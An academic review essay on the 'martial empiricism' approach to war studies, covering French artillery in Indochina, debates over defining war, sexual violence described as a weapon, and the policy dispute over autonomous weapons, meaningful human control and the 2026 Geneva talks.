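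*Weapons, Imperialism, and the Military Science of Mass Killing* (Pomarède 2026) examines empire through French artillery in the Indochina War of 1946 to 1954. It relies on officers' memoirs and on military records that France began to declassify in 2020. Here Pomarède cites Shah and Ford in support, and criticizes war studies generally for imagining military science as a technical field separate from imperial ideas. Artillery reports described the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement, as "rebels" or in terms used for animals, and also as quantities to measure and destroy. Pomarède argues that these two kinds of description supported each other and made it seem reasonable to shell villages. The army was also anxious to show that the methods of the World Wars still worked, and that a Western army could not lose to an Asian enemy.

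French gunners had used much the same methods on Germans, so racism can't explain the methods, though it might explain what counted as a target. Comparing French orders for shelling villages in Europe in 1944 with orders for shelling villages in Vietnam would help to separate the choice of methods from the choice of targets. Shah's material on dum-dum bullets already leads to India, Sudan and southern Africa, so the 2017 approach can address empire, although it had not made empire a central question.

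### Following war without defining it

In their 2020 article, Bousquet and colleagues are less interested in undisputed wars, such as the Indochina War, than in doubtful cases, such as racist militias, paramilitaries who raise money online and drug cartel assassins. They quote an American task force on drones, led by a retired general, which found that even "battlefield" and "combatant" no longer have stable meanings. They conclude that war outgrows every definition, and outgrows exact ones sooner. A researcher needs some idea of war to begin, but should keep it vague enough to change.

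Bousquet, Grove and Shah call their programme martial empiricism, after the "radical empiricism" of the American philosopher William James. James thought that experience comes first and that people sort it into observers and objects afterwards, whereas empiricists usually start with the two already separate. He also counted the relations between things as part of experience, as real as the things themselves. He wrote, "What really exists is not things made, but things in the making." A student of war who takes this approach watches how divisions such as soldier and civilian, or war and peace, come about in a particular case, and rules nothing out beforehand because it is repugnant or dull.

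Bousquet and colleagues propose three areas of study. Mobilization is the gathering of people, passions and resources for violence, which can happen without a state, as when armed groups are crowdfunded. Design covers the means of fighting, such as Shah's example of the bullet, which has to kill efficiently without causing superfluous injury. Encounter is the experience of war. They illustrate it with the French philosopher Michel Serres, who had trained for fires in the navy and was then caught in a real one. He tried to escape through a porthole and got stuck, with half his body freezing and the other half burning, and no longer knew which half was "I".

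Serres's memorable story fits James very well, since the experience seems to come before the person who has it. But the story shows what extreme danger does to a person's sense of self, and something else has to connect it to war. Although munitions were exploding on board during the fire, a sailor stuck in the porthole of a burning ferry might have felt the same.

In 2011, Tarak Barkawi and Shane Brighton proposed a firmer starting point. They complained that the social sciences had no discipline devoted to war itself, and wanted to found one on fighting. Furtado explains in *Critique of Ontological Militarism* (2023) that they use "fighting" to mean more than the exchange of fire. It is a struggle to survive and prevail whose outcome nobody can know in advance, and it can destroy a society's beliefs and institutions and create new ones. Bousquet and colleagues agree that such a discipline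 is missing but reject fighting as its foundation, because war may overturn the claim that "war is fighting" as it has overturned others.

Bousquet, Grove and Shah have a point. A man killed by a drone without warning isn't fighting anybody, and a nuclear standoff can last for decades without a shot. But they say in a footnote to their own article that they use "war", "armed conflict" and "organized and collective violence" interchangeably. That is a rough definition, which would exclude an accidental fire at sea, for instance, and it serves the same purpose as "violent intentionality" did in 2017. Their difference from Barkawi and Brighton is smaller than it looks. Both sides need violence between groups as a starting point, though Bousquet, Grove and Shah are more willing to follow war far from the battlefield.

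### Admiring war and finding it everywhere

People who write at length about war's "creativity" may come to admire it. Bousquet and colleagues call this worry "not unwarranted", but reply that "any thought worth thinking will have its dangers" and that meeting war on its own terms is part of the struggle to gain some control over it. They take much of their account of mobilization from Ernst Jünger, a German veteran, but warn readers that he turned war into a kind of redemption.

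Bousquet, Grove and Shah's reply is honest but incomplete. Wanting some control over war is already a moral aim, so they are really recommending that scholars withhold judgement during the research. That is reasonable advice for anyone reading a bullet specification. But they also need to show that condemning war early makes scholars miss things, and Pomarède is a counterexample. He writes of the "moral abomination" of modern warfare before turning to the archives, yet he still found the document and noticed what the instruction about shrapnel implied, though his moral view may have led him to overstate his conclusion.

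Another criticism is that the approach makes war the basis of all politics. Furtado calls this "ontological militarism", the habit of treating war as the key to every social relation and denying any real difference between war and peace. He criticizes Barkawi and Brighton, the political scientist Alison Howell, and two scholars who write about anti-colonial struggles, but doesn't discuss the 2020 article. He credits Shah with having noticed the same problem in Howell's work, although the 2020 article quotes Howell with approval.

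*Martial Realism and the Problem of War* (2024), the outline of a British International Studies Association conference panel, addresses the article directly. It quotes the call to "follow the trail of war wherever it leads us" alongside Furtado's criticism, and warns that war may take on "an undue ontological coherence", meaning that scholars who find war behind everything may end up treating it as one thing.

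The warning applies only in part, because Bousquet, Grove and Shah decline to offer a formula for what all wars have in common. Still, they write that "we are always in the middle of war" and describe war as having no outside. If this is meant literally, they cannot say what peace would be. They do add that war's destruction falls unevenly and that they are interested in things other than war. Their examples require only the more modest claim that nobody can understand modern societies while treating war as a side issue, and that claim is easy to defend.

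Furtado's best argument also applies to the 2017 idea of a "long tail" of weaponisation. Howell had pointed out that tinned food was developed to feed armies in the Napoleonic Wars. Furtado answers that a thing's origin doesn't settle what it is now, and that a can of soup may be part of caring for somebody. Likewise, Thomas Blanchard's lathe shaped gunstocks, but it also shaped the wooden forms shoemakers use. Someone who traces the influence of war should therefore also report where it ends. Furtado has a political reason to insist on this. French officers of the 1950s, some of them veterans of Indochina, also taught that peace no longer existed, and this doctrine let them treat any part of society as a front. He accuses Howell of using a picture of the world that those officers would have recognised, but not of sharing their politics.

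### When every war is its own case

Refusing to define war limits the evidence available, because statistical studies need many comparable cases. Statisticians call the number of cases n, and Bousquet and colleagues ask what use such a study can be when "every war is its own n". They call people who work this way "war accountants", and have in mind writers such as Steven Pinker, who argued in 2011 that war was in decline.

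Some of this is fair, because a count of wars depends on a threshold, often a thousand battle deaths, which can miss a cyberattack or a long campaign of small drone strikes. But Bousquet, Grove and Shah also make comparisons when they say that mobilization has deepened over the past few centuries and that war is not really waning. Nobody can check those claims without deciding what to compare. If each war needs its own concepts, a defender of the claims can always dismiss a contrary case as a different kind of case.

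Bousquet, Grove and Shah would probably reply that they offer a way of asking questions and make no general prediction. They also accept that war has regularities, which they want to explain rather than assume. That defence is enough for a detailed history like Shah's, which a reader can check against the letters and specifications, but not for claims about centuries. Pomarède shows a middle way by following one weapon and one principle through three kinds of war. This lets a reader ask what stayed the same without treating Verdun and Vietnam as equivalent cases.

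### The body as a weapon

Kirby (2020), in *The Body Weaponised*, tests the method on a difficult subject, sexual violence in war, which politicians and campaigners now routinely describe as a weapon. He takes from martial empiricism the ideas that war often produces strange and paradoxical effects, and that a researcher can begin among conflicting ideas without a general theory.

In 2009 an Amnesty International campaign declared rape cheaper than bullets, and in 2013 William Hague, then British foreign secretary, compared it to tanks. By Kirby's count, the UN Secretary-General's reports on the subject used words such as "weapon" or "tactic" once in 2012 and sixteen times in 2018. Kirby grants that this "weapon talk" did much good, because it helped to get the subject onto the Security Council's agenda, but he thinks it describes the violence badly. Rape is an act, like murder, whereas a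 bullet is an instrument. Campaigners who compare the two rarely say what the instrument is, although they evidently mean part of the attacker's body.

Comparing rape to a rifle assumes that commanders plan for it and train soldiers to do it, and that soldiers treat their own bodies as equipment. Yet in studies, combatants often talk about lust, loss and confusion, and much less about orders. Military writers also contradict each other. Dave Grossman, an American officer who wrote about the psychology of killing, says that soldiers resist violence at "sexual range" most strongly, but he also uses it to describe the pleasure of combat. Kirby calls the body-weapon "uncanny", meaning that it seems both familiar and alien, living and mechanical.

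The 2017 question of how something becomes a weapon is clearly useful here, because a scholar who accepted the label would look for the strategy behind each attack and might miss the attacks that had none. Kirby questions the label without suspending moral judgement. He worries that attention to perpetrators may push victims aside or direct sympathy to the wrong people. But he gives up the assumption that the most effective words for condemning an atrocity are also the most accurate for explaining it.

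The trial is less successful as a study of experience. Kirby works mainly from scholarship and advocacy, so he learns more about how people describe this violence than about how it happens. The 2020 article had warned against stopping at representations of war. Kirby also says that the uncanny doesn't explain why sexual violence is common in some wars and rare in others. Dara Kay Cohen, whose work he cites, studied that question by comparing civil wars between 1980 and 2012. She found that armed groups which abducted or press-ganged their recruits were more likely to commit widespread rape, and she thinks the rape served to bind frightened strangers into a group. Her finding supports Kirby's doubts about the slogans, and she could not have reached it by treating every war as its own case.

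## What the approach adds to the dispute over autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Governments have argued for more than ten years about whether to ban or restrict such weapons, and any rules will have to specify what states may not do. The dispute is therefore a hard test for Bousquet, Grove and Shah, who prefer not to define weapons or condemn them in advance.

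Bousquet, Grove and Shah have written little together about autonomous weapons. In 2017 they raised automated killing mainly to introduce Kindervater's study of drones, and they proposed no policy. They came closest when they remarked that anyone who wants to constrain or unmake weapons must attend to how war brings them into being. In 2020 they counted "algorithmic presences" among war's non-human participants, along with horses, dogs, pigeons and dolphins. They looked forward to research on the "burgeoning inner lives of our machines", and named "autonomous, replicating artificial combatants" as a future danger. They don't explain whether they mean the inner lives literally, but little in the dispute over weapons depends on this, because courts today wouldn't try an animal such as a cavalry horse for a war crime even though it has an inner life.

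Grove's solo work is bolder. His article *From Geopolitics to Geotechnics* (2020) considers a future of automation, "cunning machines" and "human speciation", the division of humanity into more than one species. In *Savage Ecology*, he sets out to "decenter the human from international relations" and to treat the making of the present world order as a political matter. These aims are hard to combine when a drone kills the wrong person, because the first draws attention away from individual people and the second requires holding somebody to account.

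Bousquet now leads AI-WAR, a research network at the Swedish Defence University, with Matthew Ford, the scholar of ammunition. According to Swedish Defence University's *New research network to explore AI and warfare* (2026), a Wallenberg Foundations programme is giving the network SEK 1.5 million over three years from July 2026 for seminars, workshops and grants. The programme is separately funding two doctoral students who will study AI and war, with Bousquet as their main supervisor. The topics listed in Swedish Defence University's *AI-WAR* include autonomous weapons and human control, military decision-making, and law and ethics. In his announcement, Bousquet doesn't take a side on banning autonomous weapons.

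### Why a person should decide

Campaigners usually ask for meaningful human control, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. It would require people to understand a weapon well enough, and keep enough influence over it, to answer for its use. Unlike a machine, a soldier can refuse to fire, and one who does fire can explain the decision afterwards and go to prison for it.

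The political theorist Toni Erskine explains why in *AI and the Future of IR* (2024). A moral agent has to be able to reflect on its own conduct and act on the result, and existing machines cannot do that, however well they perform. Erskine argues that states and other institutions can be moral agents too, because they can deliberate and change their policies. A duty can therefore fall on a defence ministry as well as on a pilot, but not on a drone.

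The philosopher Robert Sparrow had described the resulting responsibility gap in *Killer Robots* (2007). If a weapon is autonomous enough, its programmer did not choose the attack, its commander could not predict it, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. The law of war makes the problem more pressing because it requires a commander to judge whether the civilian harm from an attack would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The answer can change within minutes if a school bus comes down the road, so somebody has to make that judgement close enough to the attack for it to still hold.

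The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do. If he is right, a strict requirement of human control would lead to the deaths of some civilians who could have been spared, in order to keep a person accountable for the other deaths.

### What the person in the loop controls

Most academic critics of this position don't want machines to decide either, but they doubt that the person at the end of the process is really deciding. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode 2025) starts from the usual picture of human control as a loop. A person in the loop authorises each attack, while a person on the loop supervises and may have a short time to veto it. Nobody takes part if humans are off the loop. Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, thinks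 that people in or on the loop may only appear to be in control. People often trust a machine's output over their own judgement, especially under stress, and an air defence crew may have only seconds to authorise a launch.

In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said that the operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. Iranian investigators later found that the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign its radar. A person was in the loop, but much of what went wrong happened before the operator had to decide.

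Bode concludes that agency in war is distributed, meaning that people and machines jointly produce an action such as a strike. Western armed forces tend to assume that they can separate the two. They give machines the tasks that machines do best and people the rest, a model that engineers call MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". But people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, so this division of labour creates a new weakness. Networks complicate the division further. In the US Army's Project Convergence exercises, one soldier may have to control several machines at once, and those machines may use data from other AI systems.

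Bode places these arrangements on a spectrum from human to machine agency, and suggests that armed forces map where each of theirs falls. The advice is sensible, but the spectrum is hard to reconcile with her doubt that machine agency exists apart from human agency, because if nobody can separate the two, it's hard to say that one has grown at the expense of the other. A more practical measure would be how often people change the outcome. An army could slip false targets into an exercise and count how many its operators reject, since the approval of operators who accept nearly all of them has little effect on the outcome.

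Other scholars reached similar views by different routes. In *Human–Machine Autonomies* (2016), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, and Jutta Weber argue that autonomy belongs to people and machines working together, not to a machine alone. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that states change what counts as acceptable by building and using weapons, often before diplomats discuss it. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, is more worried about character. She and Neil Renic argue that systematic killing dehumanises its victims and erodes moral restraint in those who carry it out. Schwarz was also interviewed about the outsourcing of military decisions on EISA's podcast *What is...the Role of Automation in War?*

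At least two of these works do not draw on "Becoming Weapon". Bode cites none of its three authors in her policy brief, and Suchman and Weber published theirs a year earlier. The resemblance probably comes from shared reading. Bode draws on the philosopher Karen Barad, whom Bousquet and colleagues also name as an inspiration, while Schwarz's book *Death Machines* starts from Hannah Arendt and Michel Foucault.

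The idea of distributed agency therefore predates the 2017 special issue. Shah's idea of calibration is more distinctive, and it extends easily from bullets to human control. Design, testing and norms may also settle how little human attention is enough. Under a rule requiring ten seconds of human approval, any action too fast for a person to think about might then seem acceptable, as long as someone had pressed the button.

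### A drone that loses its pilot

The following case applies Bousquet, Grove and Shah's method but does not appear in their joint articles. In 2026 Ukrainian units attacked Russian supply convoys with the Hornet, an American-designed drone. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a translated report by the FRANCE 24 Observers, describes the Hornet as a polystyrene aircraft with a two-metre wingspan. It costs $6,000, carries a 4.5-kilogram payload and can fly more than 100 kilometres.

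The people involved include the pilot, the crew who launch the drone from a catapult, the commanders who choose the roads, the truck drivers below, and the engineers at Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The drone's parts include two cameras, antennas in the wings, a processor that can analyse images, and the explosive. The software depends on data about what Russian vehicles look like. Russian volunteers who took a downed Hornet apart said the Ukrainians had studied Russian drone detectors and adapted their drones to them. The surroundings include the highways around Mariupol, the jammers on some Russian vehicles, and the civilian wifi traffic that, according to a Russian blogger, masks the pilot's signal.

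A person can steer the drone while the radio link holds, and software can finish the attack if a jammer breaks the link. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told the FRANCE 24 team that the Hornet can recognise a truck, select it as a target without a connection to the pilot, and fly the final metres by itself. He added that the precise role of the AI remains unclear. The manufacturer declined to comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not reply.

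If the pilot has already chosen a truck and the software only keeps the drone on course, a person selected the target. If the software finds a truck after the pilot has lost contact, nobody selected it, and the Hornet is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. The same aircraft could be either on a single flight, depending on when a Russian transmitter interrupts the signal. Bousquet and colleagues list "the human-radio-rifle of the modern platoon" among the arrangements that make up warfare, and here Russian jamming can remove the radio from the arrangement. A lawyer who examined the drone on a workbench could learn what its software can do, but not how much control a person would have over a particular strike. This example supports the 2017 approach better than anything Bousquet, Grove and Shah wrote about machines.

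Jamming alone doesn't explain the use of autonomous software, however, because a pilot can also get around it by steering the drone through a cable. Russia introduced drones guided by optical fibre in 2024, and Ukraine quickly adopted them, according to an interview with the analyst Samuel Bendett in International Policy Digest. A cable can keep the pilot in control until the end, but it reaches tens of kilometres at most. Of 13 Hornet strikes that the FRANCE 24 team examined, nine took place more than 80 kilometres behind the front. Somebody wanted to hit trucks at that distance and accepted relying on software to do it. The instrumental view explains that choice well, as it explained the contest over roadside bombs.

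People could stop a drone of this kind at several points:

| Stage | Who could stop the strike | How |
|---|---|---|
| Design and purchase | Engineers and the defence ministry | Make the drone abandon its attack if the link fails |
| Planning | The commander | Refuse to send it over a road that civilians use |
| Launch | The crew | Leave it on the catapult |
| Flight with a working link | The pilot | Steer it away |
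| Flight after jamming | Nobody, unless the link returns | Only limits set before launch still apply |

At its attack speed of 200 kilometres an hour, the Hornet covers 500 metres in nine seconds, so even a pilot with a working link may have little time to notice a bus beside the truck. Software also gives the enemy something new to deceive. Citing Lisle's study of bomb disposal robots, Bousquet and colleagues warn that advanced armies become obsessed with perfecting their machines and forget that an opponent is trying to trick them. Russian drivers who learn what the Hornet uses to identify targets could disguise their trucks as civilian vehicles. If the Ukrainians then widened the software's definition of a target, real civilian vehicles would be in more danger.

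### More people to question

Suppose the Hornet loses its link and hits the bus. Spreading agency across everything on the list might leave nobody responsible, or it might reveal more people who should be held responsible. Most of the dispute between the two positions is about which of these happens.

Like the trees in the 2003 blackout, the jammer and the road made a difference, but neither did anything wrong. A list of contributors therefore doesn't establish who is or isn't to blame. Responsibility disappears only if someone wrongly infers from "many things caused this" that "nobody is to blame". An investigator who uses the list more carefully can work out whom to question. Did the engineers test the software on buses? Did the testers report how often it failed? Did the commander know who used that road? Who decided that the drone should attack without a link?

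Martial empiricism can help to produce such a list, but deciding who should have acted differently takes moral standards.

Most of these questions concern carelessness, but prosecutors of war crimes usually have to prove intention or something close to it. An engineer who set a recognition threshold a year earlier in another country did not mean to kill the passengers. The investigation could therefore find many people who had duties before the strike but nobody whom a court could convict, which would leave the gap Sparrow described. States can fill part of this gap because they are already legally responsible for what their armed forces do. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has also proposed "war torts", under which a state would owe compensation for serious violations by its autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime.

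Anna Danielsson and Kristin Ljungkvist reconsider human agency in military targeting in *A Choking(?) Engine of War* (2023). A targeting process that looks smooth and mechanical from outside may depend on people who question a target or ask for another image. Rules on human control could protect their ability to delay the process.

Schwarz and Renic's worry is harder to answer. If routine killing weakens people's ability to see that they face a moral choice, a clearer account of their duties won't restore it. Bode takes this seriously, and insists that recognising distributed agency doesn't remove the need for good human judgement. Her position is closer to that of the advocates of meaningful control than their different vocabularies suggest, especially since many of those advocates now want control throughout a weapon's life. So broad a requirement risks leaving nobody in particular responsible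 for meeting it. A workable rule would name a responsible person at each stage and give at least one of them the time and authority to call off the attack.

### Does targeting software need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The requirement plainly applies to an explosive drone, but less obviously to software that only recommends targets.

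In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that an Israeli program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of his sources said they spent about twenty seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its systems were merely tools for analysts.

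Software of this kind doesn't fire anything, but the treaty covers methods of warfare as well as weapons. A procedure in which software nominates people as targets and officers approve them within seconds looks very much like such a method. Bode, drawing on Klaudia Klonowska's work on Article 36, notes that the output of these systems lacks the context needed to understand how people's behaviour changes, a flaw that a legal review ought to catch.

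In 2017, Bousquet, Grove and Shah refused to sort objects into weapons and non-weapons, which is useful here although it seemed unhelpful to lawyers. The same program might schedule truck repairs in one office and pick bombing targets in another, so a reviewer has to examine what it connects to. The review also needs a limit, since maps and weather forecasts help armies hit things too. One reasonable test is whether a change in the software's output would normally change whom or what the army attacks. Bode similarly suggests that a large machine role may be less troubling in data processing than in nominating targets. Lawyers would also need to repeat the review whenever the army linked the software to a new weapon or cut the time for approval.

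### After Geneva

In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, met in Geneva and agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The campaign Stop Killer Robots put the number of supporters at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that the talks ended without a treaty mandate.

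Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording was weakened over a week of talks. States began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol. By about two o'clock on the last morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, also quotes Schwarz, who called the result a "damp squib outcome that threatens human control and human life". Schwarz's criticism suggests that a scholar can worry about what machines do to human judgement and still want firm rules to protect it.

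Before the conference, Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, asked how far a future instrument on lethal autonomous weapons would meet the challenges of algorithmic warfare. If states cover only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, they will leave out the software that recommends targets to people. If they define those weapons by their parts, they will have trouble with the Hornet. They would do better to limit where and for how long a weapon may operate, what it may attack and what it must do when it loses contact. "Becoming Weapon" offers a good reason for such limits but is not their source. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limits on targets, area and duration, along with human supervision, in 2021 without needing a theory of assemblages.

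Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block a binding text in 2028. Supporters of a ban on land mines met the same obstacle there in the 1990s, so they negotiated a separate treaty, which most states joined, though the United States and Russia did not.
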